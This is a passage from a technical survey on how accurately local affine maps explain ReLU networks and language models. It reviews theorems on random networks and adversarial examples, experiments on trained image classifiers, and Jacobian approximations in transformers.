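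If every $a_j$ is $+1$ instead, nothing cancels and the value error grows with the square of the distance. Doubling the step then multiplies the error by 4 instead of 2.8. At $\rho = 0.01$ the error is about 0.002 with 10,000 neurons and 0.02 with a million, whereas the error with random signs doesn't depend on the width. For a fixed tolerance, then, aligned signs are worse, and increasingly so in wider networks. (The aligned network's output is also much larger, about 40 with 10,000 neurons, so its error is actually smaller as a share of the output.)

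All this applies to a direction chosen without looking at the weights. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, the errors might happen to line up in some other direction, and most of the work in the proofs goes into ruling this out.

### Why near-linearity produces adversarial examples

The theorems come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs very close to $x$ that the network classifies differently. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested in 2015 that these exist because neural networks are too close to linear. Montanari and Wu (2022) lay out the reasoning in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

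Suppose that $f(x) = w\cdot x$, where $x$ has $d$ dimensions and $w$ points in a random direction. When $d$ is large, $w$ is almost perpendicular to $x$, so the output is small, around $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt d$. But a step along $w$ or $-w$ changes the output by $\|w\|$ per unit of length. A step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ in one of these directions therefore brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. For an image with 784 pixels, that step is about 1/28 of the image's norm.

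A ReLU network has adversarial examples if its local affine map remains a good approximation over a large enough ball. This holds if the network's map drift stays well below the size of its Jacobian throughout that ball.

An explanation can therefore hold over a wide ball even when the output changes sign inside it. In the one-layer network above, with 784 inputs, a step of length about 1 in a well-chosen direction flips the sign. By the rough calculation, this step changes the coefficients by about 15% and, with 10,000 neurons, crosses something like a hundred boundaries. The local affine map at $x$ still predicts the flip, so a change of class does not by itself show that the explanation no longer holds.

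Conversely, a nearby sign flip does not show that the network is nearly linear. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proves, without bounding the map drift, that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples. The proof relies on the fact that rotating the input does not change the statistics of a random first layer. Among the rotated copies of an input, a substantial share get a positive output and a substantial share get a negative one. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any set that takes up a substantial share of the space, so nearly every input has a neighbour with the opposite sign. This would hold however nonlinear the network was between the two points. Unlike the earlier proofs, it gives no method for finding the neighbour.

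### Shrinking networks and single hidden layers

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) study random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They prove that following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, very probably flips the sign of the output.

The proof scales the input to length $\sqrt d$ and considers a ball around it with a radius of order $\sqrt{\log d}$. Within the ball, each layer's vector of pre-activations moves a distance of at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$, so at most about $\log d$ of the clearly active neurons in a layer can switch off. The remaining neurons are enough because a random matrix that maps many dimensions to few can still reach every output direction after losing a large share of its columns, and a product of such matrices stays bounded away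 from zero. The gradient's length therefore stays above a constant throughout the ball.

However, a gradient can change direction without changing length, so this does not bound the map drift. Daniely and Schacham did not need such a bound, because their procedure recalculates the gradient continuously and follows it as it turns. They also ran a small experiment on trained networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer, which classified MNIST digits as even or odd. With the images scaled to length 28, the classification flipped within a distance of a few units in most of 1,000 test cases. This shows that trained networks can be similarly sensitive, but it does not measure how linear they are.

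Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, bound the drift for the network in the calculation above. They prove that a single step of roughly constant length along the gradient very probably flips the sign of the output for an input of length $\sqrt d$. The theorem applies when the hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input (at least of order $d\log^2 d$ neurons) but narrower than about $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

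For ReLU networks, the central step is a bound on the worst drift in any direction. For every radius $R$ between 1 and $\sqrt d/2$, with high probability,

$$\max_{\|v\|\le R}\|J(x+v)-J(x)\| \;\le\; 20\Big(R\,\log^2(Rn)\sqrt{\tfrac{\log d}{d}}\Big)^{1/4} + 40\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{n}}\,\log(Rn).$$

Since $\|x\| = \sqrt d$, the ratio $R/\sqrt d$ is roughly the angle $\theta$. The first term is therefore roughly $\theta^{1/4}$, apart from logarithms, whereas the rough calculation gave $\theta^{1/2}$. At least part of this gap comes from the proof. Bubeck and colleagues first show, as in the calculation, that a neuron switches with probability at most about $\theta$, up to a logarithmic factor. They then use a general inequality to separate the event of switching from the size of the neuron's weights. This replaces the probability by its square root, which halves the exponent in the drift.

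The second term comes from the kinks in the ReLU function. To cover every point in the ball, the proof lays a fine grid over it, bounds the drift at each grid point and then deals with the points in between. This last step would be easy with a smooth activation function, because the gradient could barely change between neighbouring grid points. With ReLU, even a tiny movement can cross an activation boundary. Bubeck and colleagues show that at most $4d$ of the $n$ neurons can switch within the grid spacing, and that these neurons contribute only about $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the gradient, which is small only if the layer is much wider than the input.

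As $d$ grows and $n$ grows sufficiently faster, the bound tends to zero for any radius that is a small enough fraction of $\sqrt d$, while the length of the Jacobian stays near 0.7. The network is then nearly affine over a ball that contains a very large number of exact activation regions.

Bubeck and colleagues also searched for sign flips in random networks with one to six hidden layers, using 10,000 combinations of network and input per setting. With one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the sign in every case once both the input dimension and the width exceeded 50. Deeper networks reached 100% at larger sizes. This suggests that networks of ordinary size may already be nearly linear, though a gradient step tests the network only along a single line.

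Montanari and Wu later removed the upper limit on width and allowed many other activation functions, but they proved approximate linearity only along the gradient direction. Their theorem therefore extends the result on adversarial examples to wider networks without giving a lower bound on the approximate validity radius.

### Deeper networks

Bartlett and colleagues extend the drift bound to any fixed number of hidden layers $L$. Their networks have independent Gaussian weights, no biases and one output, with the weights scaled so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest widths, counting the input as a layer, and let $\|x\| = \sqrt d$. The widths may differ a lot, as long as none is exponentially larger than another. The bound holds if all widths are large and each is at most a fixed power of every other.

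The ball has radius

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{d_{\min}}}{(L\log d_{\max})^{80L}}.$$

With high probability, the Jacobian $J(x)$ has length at least $1/2^{L+1}$, and the Jacobian at any other point in the ball of radius $R$ differs from it by at most $C^L/(\log d_{\max})^L$ for some constant $C$. As a network with a fixed number of layers widens, the lower bound on the length stays constant, the bound on the difference tends to zero, and $R$ grows without limit.

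The lower bound on the Jacobian relies on a symmetry of Gaussian weights. At a fixed input, the neurons' on and off states affect the Jacobian's distribution as independent coin flips would. One can therefore treat the Jacobian as a product of random matrices with about half of the neurons deleted at random, and such a product shrinks by at most a constant factor per layer.

To bound the drift, Bartlett and colleagues bound each layer's term in their decomposition of the gradient difference. They first show that the ball's image in each layer stays small compared with the length of the activations at $x$. This means that few neurons can switch apart from those with a small total input at $x$, which are rare when the weights are Gaussian.

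The drift must be small at every point of the ball simultaneously, so a bound for one input is not enough. A grid extends the bound to the whole ball, as in the one-layer proof, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the space it covers. A narrow layer reduces this dimension. If the input passes through a layer of 100 neurons before reaching a layer of 10,000, everything the later layer receives depends on only 100 numbers. Bartlett and colleagues therefore place a new grid at each layer that is narrower than all the layers before it, and treat each group of layers between these bottlenecks separately.

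The argument for a layer's term then depends on the layer's width relative to the narrowest layer before it. If the layer is not much wider, counting the neurons that can switch is enough. These neurons are a small fraction of the layer, and the vector of effects on the output points in a random direction, so their entries make up only a small part of its length. If the layer is much wider, the weight matrix can stretch its input by a large factor, so the count is not enough. The proof then adapts an argument by Bubeck and colleagues, which uses the randomness of the weights to show that the switching neurons' contributions mostly cancel.

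### How much the guarantees promise

The theorem on deeper networks requires

$$d_{\min} \ge (CL\log d_{\max})^{240L}\,\log(1/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Even if $C$ were only 1, a network with one hidden layer and equal widths would need about $10^{781}$ neurons (leaving aside networks of one or two neurons). The bound of Bubeck and colleagues has explicit constants and is less extreme, but it too is uninformative at practical sizes. For 784 inputs, 10,000 neurons and a radius of 1, it limits the drift to 137, when the Jacobian itself has a length of about 0.7. The limit falls below 0.7 only for inputs with more than $10^{20}$ features. These numbers reflect what the proofs can establish. The actual drift may be far smaller, as the rough calculation suggests, but the theorems cannot vouch for any particular network.

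There is also a difference between being nearly affine and staying within a fixed tolerance. The theorems compare the drift with the size of the Jacobian, so they promise that the value error is small relative to the change the map predicts over a long step. Over the full radius $R$, that change is huge, and a small percentage of it can exceed any tolerance. From the drift inequality, the guaranteed approximate validity radius is only about

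$$r_\tau(x) \;\ge\; \tau\,\frac{(\log d_{\max})^L}{C^L},$$

which is far smaller than $R$ in very wide networks. It does increase with width, though, while the exact radius shrinks. In this limit the two measures of trust move in opposite directions.

The number of layers has to stay fixed as the widths grow. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random network with at least $d^3$ hidden layers, all of the same very large width, is almost constant on the unit sphere. With probability at least 0.9, its output varies by no more than a fraction of about $\sqrt{(\log d)/d}$ between any two points on the sphere. Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs. If they start out perpendicular, the angle falls to about 71 degrees after one layer and 60 after two, and after enough layers the network's outputs for the two inputs are nearly the same.

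Such a network has no adversarial examples on the sphere, because its output has the same sign everywhere. Its local affine map may still be inaccurate, because a nearly constant function can contain small, steep ramps. For 784 inputs, $d^3$ is about 480 million layers. Bartlett and colleagues do not know how the sensitivity changes at intermediate depths.

### After training

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) answers this question for the special case of networks with one hidden layer trained in the lazy regime, where each neuron's incoming weights move by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$. Very wide networks can fit their training data with changes this small.

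Their proof shows that training can change the state of only about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ neurons at a given input, so the trained network still behaves mostly like the random one. Within a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, its drift is small compared with its Jacobian, provided the width lies between $d^{2.4}$ and an exponential limit. The result holds for all weights in the lazy regime at once, so it doesn't depend on the training algorithm. It also holds if all the hidden weights of such a network are multiplied by the same positive number, since this scales the output and the Jacobian by the same factor.

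Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, all with a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped the output shrank like $1/\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts. They then trained networks on adversarial examples while limiting how far the weights could move. For perturbations of one fifth of the image's length, accuracy under attack dropped to zero when the limit was well below about $25/\sqrt n$. When the limit was slightly above that value, training could produce networks that withstood the attack completely.

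The experiment doesn't show that networks stop being nearly linear once they leave the lazy regime. A network can also resist attacks by having a smaller gradient, and it may then be just as close to affine as before, or closer. Wang and colleagues measured the size of the gradient in their normally trained networks, but not how much it changed from one input to another.

Other work on trained networks explains adversarial examples without relying on near-linearity. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses gradient descent in networks with one hidden layer on clustered data, and finds that each neuron's weights become a weighted average of several useful features. If training makes neurons resemble one another in this way, their effects are no longer independent, and the cancellation that keeps the error small in random networks may not occur.

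## Measurements on trained image classifiers

In trained image classifiers, the number of boundaries a path crosses is a poor indicator of how nonlinear the network is along that path. The most direct evidence comes from *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022). Experiments on digit classifiers also suggest that neighbouring regions tend to have similar local maps, and that a few maps can sometimes replace many. All these measurements date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly concern small networks, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models in use today. None of them is an approximate validity radius, although some are close enough to show what one might look like.

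### Stepping from boundary to boundary

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that counting all of a network's regions is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. Researchers therefore count the regions along a line. The simplest way is to compare activation patterns at equally spaced points, but this can miss regions narrower than the spacing. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm instead divides a line segment into the exact stretches on which the network is affine. Gamba and colleagues' method does the same by moving directly from each boundary to the next.

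Suppose that the input is at $x$ and moves in direction $u$. After a step $\lambda u$ within the current region, neuron $j$ has pre-activation $z_j(x) + \lambda\,\nabla z_j(x)\cdot u$, which reaches zero at

$$\lambda_j = -\frac{z_j(x)}{\nabla z_j(x)\cdot u}.$$

The smallest positive $\lambda_j$ gives the next crossing. The formula for the exact radius is similar, but it divides by the full length of the gradient instead of its component along $u$, because the nearest boundary can lie in any direction.

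The algorithm moves the input to the crossing, updates the activation pattern and solves for the next crossing. It stops when the pattern matches that of the segment's endpoint. Activation regions are convex, so the rest of the segment crosses no more boundaries.

In the earlier example $\max(0,\,a-2b-1.2)$, the second-layer neuron switches on at 0.2. At 0.5, $b$ switches on and changes that neuron's slope from 1 to $-1$, so the neuron switches off at 0.8. An algorithm that did not update the slopes would miss the crossing at 0.8.

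Each step needs only one forward pass. The network processes the point and the direction together, multiplying both by the same weights and masks but adding the biases only to the point. To avoid getting stuck on a boundary it has just reached, the algorithm ignores steps shorter than $10^{-6}$. About 2% of the regions it found were no wider than this, so the counts are nearly complete.

### The paths and the networks

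Gamba and colleagues traced 1,024 closed paths, each built from one training image in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes). They shifted the image to eight positions around a circle with a radius of four pixels, so that neighbouring copies were about three pixels apart, and joined the copies by straight segments in input space. The midpoint of each segment is the average of two shifted copies, so the paths stay near real images even though most points on them are blends.

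Most of the comparisons use two networks. VGG8 is a plain convolutional network with eight layers, and its CIFAR-10 version has 174,116 parameters. ResNet18 has 18 layers, with shortcut connections that skip some of them, and the narrow version used here has 700,042 parameters. Neither network uses batch normalization, which rescales each layer's pre-activations. Both use average pooling instead of max-pooling, so all their boundaries come from ReLU neurons.

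Each closed path crossed an average of roughly 78,000 regions in VGG8, or nearly 10,000 per segment, and about four times as many in ResNet18. Tracing one VGG8 path takes about as many forward passes as training a network for 200 epochs (complete passes through the training images), although the algorithm can trace many segments in parallel.

### Absolute deviation and what it leaves out

To measure how much a network bends along a segment, Gamba and colleagues compare its output with the straight line, or chord, that joins the values at the two ends. For a segment from $x$ to $x+u$ and an output $f_k$, the absolute deviation is

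$$\mathrm{AD}_k = \|u\|\int_0^1 \Big|\,f_k(x+tu) - \big[(1-t)f_k(x) + t f_k(x+u)\big]\Big|\,dt,$$

which is the area between the network's graph and the chord. They add up the areas over a closed path and then take the Euclidean norm over all the logits to get one number.

Unlike a region count, this measure distinguishes all three one-input networks compared earlier. Networks (a) and (b) have their boundaries in the same places, but the deviation between $x=0$ and $x=1$ is 0.000025 in (a), where the slope changes alternate in sign, and 0.083 in (b), where they all have the same sign. It is 0.25 in (c), which has only one boundary.

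But the chord is not the local affine map. The chord uses the network's value at the far end of the segment, whereas someone relying on the explanation at $x$ has only the slope and value at $x$. The two are related. If $e(t)$ is the signed error of the local affine map at $x + tu$, then the gap between the network and the chord is

$$e(t) - t\,e(1).$$

If the local map's error grows in proportion to distance, the network's deviation from the chord is zero. In network (c), the slope changes from 1 to 3 at $x=0.5$. Moving this change to $x=0.01$ reduces the deviation from 0.25 to about 0.01, but increases the error at $x=1$ of the local affine map at zero from 1 to 1.98.

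The inference does work in the other direction. Since $|e(t) - t\,e(1)|$ is at most $|e(t)| + t\,|e(1)|$, the largest value error on the segment must be at least

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{AD}_k}{\|u\|}.$$

If the deviation per unit of length is large, the local map at $x$ must therefore be inaccurate somewhere on the segment, and by symmetry so must the local map at the other end. If the deviation is small, either map may or may not be accurate along the segment. Absolute deviation also averages over one path, while the approximate validity radius depends on the worst error in a ball.

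### Region counts against deviation

If each boundary contributed a similar amount of bending, paths that crossed more regions would have larger deviations. Gamba and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the paths in the same order, $-1$ when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Across all the networks, the correlation ranged from $-0.15$ to $0.27$. The lowest value came from VGG8 trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and no data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and flipped copies). The highest came from ResNet18 trained with 100% label noise. Even there, the order by region count accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the order by deviation. (Gamba and colleagues describe the correlation for VGG8 without augmentation as negative on both datasets, but their own table has 0.00 for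 CIFAR-100.)

These correlations are lower than one might expect from path length alone. Shifting a high-contrast image moves it farther in pixel space than shifting a pale one, and a longer path should cross more boundaries and enclose more area, which would raise the correlation.

Gamba and colleagues also compared pairs of networks on the same paths. One network in each pair was trained on a task that should make its function bend more, such as fitting false labels, which requires separating images that look alike. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 paths on which that network had the higher deviation or crossed more regions, averaged over three training runs.

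| Comparison | VGG8, higher deviation | VGG8, more regions | ResNet18, higher deviation | ResNet18, more regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation against augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| 20% false labels against none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 40% false labels against none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| 60% false labels against none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| 80% false labels against none | 100% | 0% | 99% | 91% |
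| 100% false labels against none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In VGG8, label noise increased the deviation on nearly every path while reducing the number of regions, so region counts alone would wrongly suggest that noise made the network straighter. In ResNet18, training with augmentation produced more regions but less deviation. The 66% for VGG8 is an average across training runs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

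Region counts sometimes agree with deviation. When Gamba and colleagues compared networks before and after training, deviation was higher after training on every path, and the region count was higher on 79% to 100% of paths, depending on the setting. Deviation does not distinguish every level of difficulty, since its median did not separate 40% from 60% label noise in VGG8, or 60% from 80% in ResNet18.

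A weakness of the comparisons with noisy labels is that they use absolute deviation, which is measured in logits. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles this deviation without moving any boundary or changing any predicted class. The networks with noisy labels trained until they fitted every label, whereas those with clean CIFAR-10 labels stopped once their loss fell below 0.19. If the noisy networks ended up with larger logits, some of the increase in deviation comes from that difference in scale. Absolute deviation is still the right measure for a user with a fixed tolerance in logits, but it doesn't measure how much the network bends relative to the changes that the local map predicts.

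### Wider networks

The most interesting experiment for comparing the two radii varies the width of ResNet18. Gamba and colleagues trained versions with a base width (the number of channels in the first stage) of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% false labels. They trained each version for 400 epochs without augmentation or explicit regularization.

The test error fell up to width 4, rose until width 16, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. At width 16, the interpolation threshold, the network is just large enough to fit every training label, including the false ones. Wider networks also fit all the false labels, but this harms their predictions on new images less.

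Except in the smallest networks, absolute deviation followed the same course. It was low up to width 4, peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell. The number of regions rose throughout. Beyond the threshold, a wider network therefore crosses more boundaries on the same path but stays closer to its chords.

This fits the calculation for random networks, where the exact radius shrinks with width but the map drift does not grow. In the trained networks, the deviation fell as width increased. Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions become more alike as the network widens. That is plausible, but the deviation could also have fallen because the individual slope changes cancelled more often or because the logits shrank.

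Below the threshold, deviation and region count rose together, so someone who studied only the narrower networks could reasonably have taken the count as a measure of nonlinearity. It is unclear how much of the pattern would remain with correct labels, because the peak in test error comes from fitting incorrect labels.

The choice of path probably does not explain the difference between the measures. In ResNet18, deviation also separated networks trained on clean labels from those trained with 20% label noise when measured on open paths through image copies shifted by one pixel, and even on closed paths through random noise images. The region count separated them poorly on paths close to training images, the paths that matter most for explaining predictions.

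### The shape of a region and the maps next door

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, examined individual linear regions. Their main networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and classified MNIST digits. They compared ordinary training with training that used batch normalization or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Test accuracy was between 97.5% and 98.3% in every case.

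An exact region can extend far beyond its exact radius. For each of 1,000 test images, Zhang and Wu searched the image's exact region for the input with the highest predicted probability of each digit, and recorded the distance from the image to the farthest of these ten inputs. With ordinary training, this distance averaged 26.4 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 23.8 at 0.0001. Pixel values ran from $-1$ to 1, so changing every pixel by one grey level moves an image about 0.22. On average, the regions therefore extended more than a hundred times that far in at least one direction, although their nearest boundaries are typically much closer than 0.22. Batch normalization reduced the average distance to 14.9 and 7.6 at the two learning rates, while dropout left it at about 25.

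The predicted class often changed within these regions. With ordinary training, the exact region of a test image contained an average of 8.8 of the ten classes at the lower learning rate and 1.1 at the higher rate. The local affine map is exact throughout the region, so it predicts all of these changes correctly. However, most inputs in these regions would not look like real digits, and real test images almost never share a region.

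To compare the maps of neighbouring regions, Zhang and Wu moved each test image a distance of up to 0.2 in 100 random directions. This is slightly less than the distance produced by changing every pixel by one grey level. They chose only directions $v$ for which $J(x)v = 0$. Under the local affine map at $x$, no logit changes along such a direction, so any change is entirely value error. Although this set-up suited direct measurement of value error, Zhang and Wu measured something closer to map drift. In each new region, they took the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits and calculated the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the one at the original image.

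They found that the gradients in surrounding regions pointed in similar directions to the original, slightly less so with batch normalization. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, except that dropout also reduced the similarity a little. They show the cosines as plots of their distribution, without summary figures, and a high cosine can still leave considerable drift. If two gradients have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$, the distance between them is

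$$\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

times that length. A cosine of 0.99 means a drift of 14%, and 0.9 means 45%. If the lengths also differ, the drift can be slightly smaller than this or much larger.

The result comes from networks with only three hidden layers and may not carry over to deep ones. Zhang and Wu point to earlier work on shattered gradients, which found that gradients at nearby inputs rapidly become less similar as layers are added, until they resemble white noise. Gamba and colleagues' ResNet18 is deeper, but they measured its outputs rather than its gradients, and outputs can stay close to a straight line while the gradients vary greatly.

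Giving up exactness can also make neighbouring explanations more consistent. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) builds a linear explanation from a connected subset of the neurons that are on. If this subset reaches through all the layers, the explanation stays the same while those neurons stay on, however many others switch. In the paper's small worked example, the full local map has one first-layer neuron that contributes 3, another that contributes $-1$, and an offset of 1, so the output is 3. The explanation keeps the first neuron but not the second and gives 4, so it would fail any tolerance below 1 even at the input it explains. Consistency across regions is therefore not evidence that this method's explanations predict the network's output accurately.

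### Replacing thousands of maps with a few

If a network's local maps are similar enough, a few of them might be able to replace the full set. Sattelberg and colleagues tested this with a clustering experiment on four MNIST networks: a dense network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, a small convolutional network, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. The last two are large architectures designed for photographs.

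For each of the ten outputs, the researchers collected the coefficients and offsets of the local maps at 60,000 training images. They grouped these with K-means clustering, which represents each group of similar vectors by its average, or centre. For each test image, they calculated the local map, replaced each of its ten rows with the nearest centre for that output, and predicted the digit with the highest resulting score. The table shows how many of the 10,000 test images were classified correctly.

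| Centres per output | Dense | Convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,679 | 6,766 | 974 | 1,432 |
| 10 | 9,231 | 8,639 | 9,660 | 8,166 |
| 100 | 9,434 | 9,382 | 9,689 | 8,458 |
| 1,000 | 9,508 | 9,586 | 9,695 | 8,982 |
| 10,000 | 9,554 | 9,696 | 9,752 | 9,381 |
| Original network | 9,603 | 9,807 | 9,908 | 9,892 |

In the first row, each output has only one centre, so every test image gets the same affine map, the average of all the training maps. For the dense network, this average classifies fairly well, and Sattelberg and colleagues note that it comes close to the best possible linear classifier. For Inception-v3, the average is no better than guessing, so the network's local maps are not small variations on one map that works everywhere.

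With ten centres per output, Inception-v3's correct labels rise from 974 to 9,660. This increase may overstate how well the network's many local maps fall into a few groups, because each test image's own map selects the centres, separately for each output. The ten outputs can therefore combine their centres in up to ten billion ways. The choice of centre may also reveal which digit the network recognized. This would happen if, for each output, the ten clusters corresponded to the ten digits, and even a crude centre could then produce the right label. Sattelberg and colleagues do not report whether the clusters correspond to the digits.

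The label depends only on which score is highest, so the scores can be far from the original logits and still give the correct label. Accuracy therefore does not measure fidelity to the network. Given the drop in correct labels, at least 248 predictions must have changed for Inception-v3 with ten centres, and at least 1,726 for ResNet-152. The true numbers could be higher, because some images may have gone from wrong to right. These counts do not measure the value error. Sattelberg and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can hide meaningful differences, but they do so when discussing another experiment, in which they translated one network's local maps into another's.

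Still, the ResNet-152 column is informative because the test is lenient. It uses 10,000 centres per output, or one for every six training images, and selects among them using each test image's own map. Even so, the clustered maps label 511 fewer images correctly than the original network. Replacing a map in this network with one of those most similar to it evidently loses something that matters for the prediction. Sattelberg and colleagues also warn that MNIST is simple and nearly linear, so the clusters may look more successful than they would on harder images.

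A stricter test would reuse maps from training images without consulting the test image's own map. Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021), in *TropEx*, developed an algorithm that extracts affine functions from a network at given data points. It draws on tropical algebra, in which taking a maximum plays the role of addition and ordinary addition plays the role of multiplication. In this language, each output of a ReLU network is the difference between two maxima:

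$$f(x) = \max_i\,(p_i\cdot x + q_i) \;-\; \max_k\,(r_k\cdot x + s_k).$$

Each maximum runs over an enormous number of affine functions. Keeping only those that attain one of the two maxima at some training point gives a shorter formula that is still exact at every training point. At a new input, each shortened maximum is either correct or too low, and if both are too low, the errors partly cancel. Comparing the remaining functions' values at the new input determines which ones to use, so the formula doesn't need an activation pattern from the original network.

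Gamba and colleagues describe *TropEx* as a way to compress a network to the regions that contain training data, and report that the compressed network recovers part of the original performance. Trimmel and colleagues found that convolutional and fully connected networks differ significantly in how they use their linear regions to generalize, so how well the affine maps from training regions work on new images may depend on the architecture.

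## Affine approximations in language models

Most current language models have no exact affine regions, because the functions they compute are curved everywhere. A local affine map can still be accurate over some distance, and several studies have measured its error. The map often stays accurate within a single layer even when one feature changes a lot. It is much less reliable across many layers, where its relative error for the most important components ranged from 7% to 69% in one set of tests.

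### Why there is no exact region

Language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has three nonlinear parts, none of which switches on and off as a ReLU does.

The MLP is the part of a language model most like a hidden layer in an ordinary network, but its neurons usually have smooth activation functions. Swish, for example, multiplies its input by a sigmoid, a gate that moves gradually from 0 to 1 without reaching either. Attention mixes information from different tokens, using weights that a softmax calculates from the token vectors themselves. Normalization divides each vector by a measure of its own size.

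The smooth activations in these language models have no on and off states, so there is no activation pattern and the exact radius is undefined. The radius could instead be defined as that of the largest ball on which the model is affine, but it would then be zero. These activations are analytic, so a model that was affine on any ball would be affine everywhere. With ReLU neurons, attention and normalization would still curve the function. Only the MLP, as a function of its own input, would have regions where it is exactly affine.

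The approximate validity radius still makes sense. The local affine map becomes the first-order Taylor expansion, $A_x(x') = f(x) + J(x)(x'-x)$, and its value error depends on curvature. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives the standard bound for the log-odds of a behaviour as a function of a model's internal representation. If the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has norm at most $L$ throughout a neighbourhood, the error is at most $L/2$ times the squared distance. Hence

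$$r_\tau(x) \ge \sqrt{2\tau/L},$$

as long as the ball stays inside the neighbourhood. With $L = 0.2$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the radius is at least 1, and quadrupling the tolerance doubles it. The derivation assumes that a finite $L$ exists. Using it on a real model would require the worst curvature anywhere in the neighbourhood.

### Frozen gates

In a ReLU network without biases, the offset of the local affine map is zero, so the Jacobian times the input gives the output exactly. Many open-weight language models also have no biases in their linear layers, but for them this product does not equal the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, restores the equality by changing how the software calculates derivatives. The method holds the nonlinear factor in each activation function, the attention weights and the divisors in the normalization layers constant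 at their values for the given prompt. The remaining operations are linear and combine into one matrix per input token.

Golden tested these matrices on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The matrices reproduced the output vector with an error of about one millionth of the vector's standard deviation at 32-bit precision and about one thousandth at 16-bit precision.

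This match holds only at the prompt, and the frozen map's slope is wrong even there because the map leaves out how the gates change with the input. For a single Swish neuron at $x = 1$, the gate value is 0.731, so the frozen map is $0.731x$. The true slope is 0.928 because raising $x$ also increases the gate value. At $x = 1.1$, the frozen map is off by 0.021 and the true local affine map by 0.0015. At $x = 1.01$, the errors are 0.0020 and 0.000015. Making the step ten times smaller therefore reduces the frozen map's error about tenfold and the true map's error about a hundredfold.

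The true Jacobian and the frozen map differ more starkly with normalization. Doubling a vector before normalization leaves the result unchanged. The true Jacobian correctly predicts no change along the vector's direction, but the frozen map predicts that the result doubles.

This helps explain why the ordinary Jacobian failed Golden's reconstruction test. Golden multiplied it by the input without adding an offset, and for a normalization layer that product is zero. Adding the offset $f(x) - J(x)x$ makes the true local map match the output at $x$ by construction. So the test doesn't show that the frozen map is the better local approximation.

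Golden acknowledges that the frozen matrices would be very different a short distance from the original input, but considers this less important for language models because real prompts supply only a discrete set of token vectors. In one experiment, Golden takes the frozen map of an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixes its output into the model's processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The map imposed the content of its own prompt, which is useful for steering the model but does not predict its normal response to the new prompt.

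### Large steps within one layer

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features, or latents, from a large dictionary. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, each keeping the 32 largest latents. A penalty during training pushed most entries of the Jacobian between the two sets of latents towards zero.

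They then tested how far the true Jacobian's predictions hold. Starting from the latents of a real token, they lowered one input latent by 1, a large step given the median latent value of 2.5, and kept the others fixed. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the size of the change in the output latent nearly matched the Jacobian's prediction for 97.7% of 10 million pairs of input and output latents.

Farnik and colleagues also varied the input latent over a wide range and plotted the output latent. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were flat on one side of a threshold and jumped to a sloping line on the other, and 2% had some other shape. Most of the failed predictions occurred when subtracting 1 moved the input latent across one of these thresholds. The jumps probably come from the second autoencoder, which sets a latent to zero when it drops out of the top 32, and not from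 the MLP.

The 97.7% may overstate how much the Jacobian predicts. Training penalizes the Jacobian's entries to push them towards zero, so many pairs may match only because the predicted and actual changes are both negligible. The penalty also increased the share of curves that were straight, compared with ordinary autoencoders. The test changes one latent at a time, whereas a different token would change many at once.

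A whole transformer layer also includes attention and normalization. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) checks 46 layer Jacobians by adding an activation vector, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, to the layer's input. For $|\alpha|$ below 0.1, the error of the linear prediction was around 5%.

### Replacing an activation

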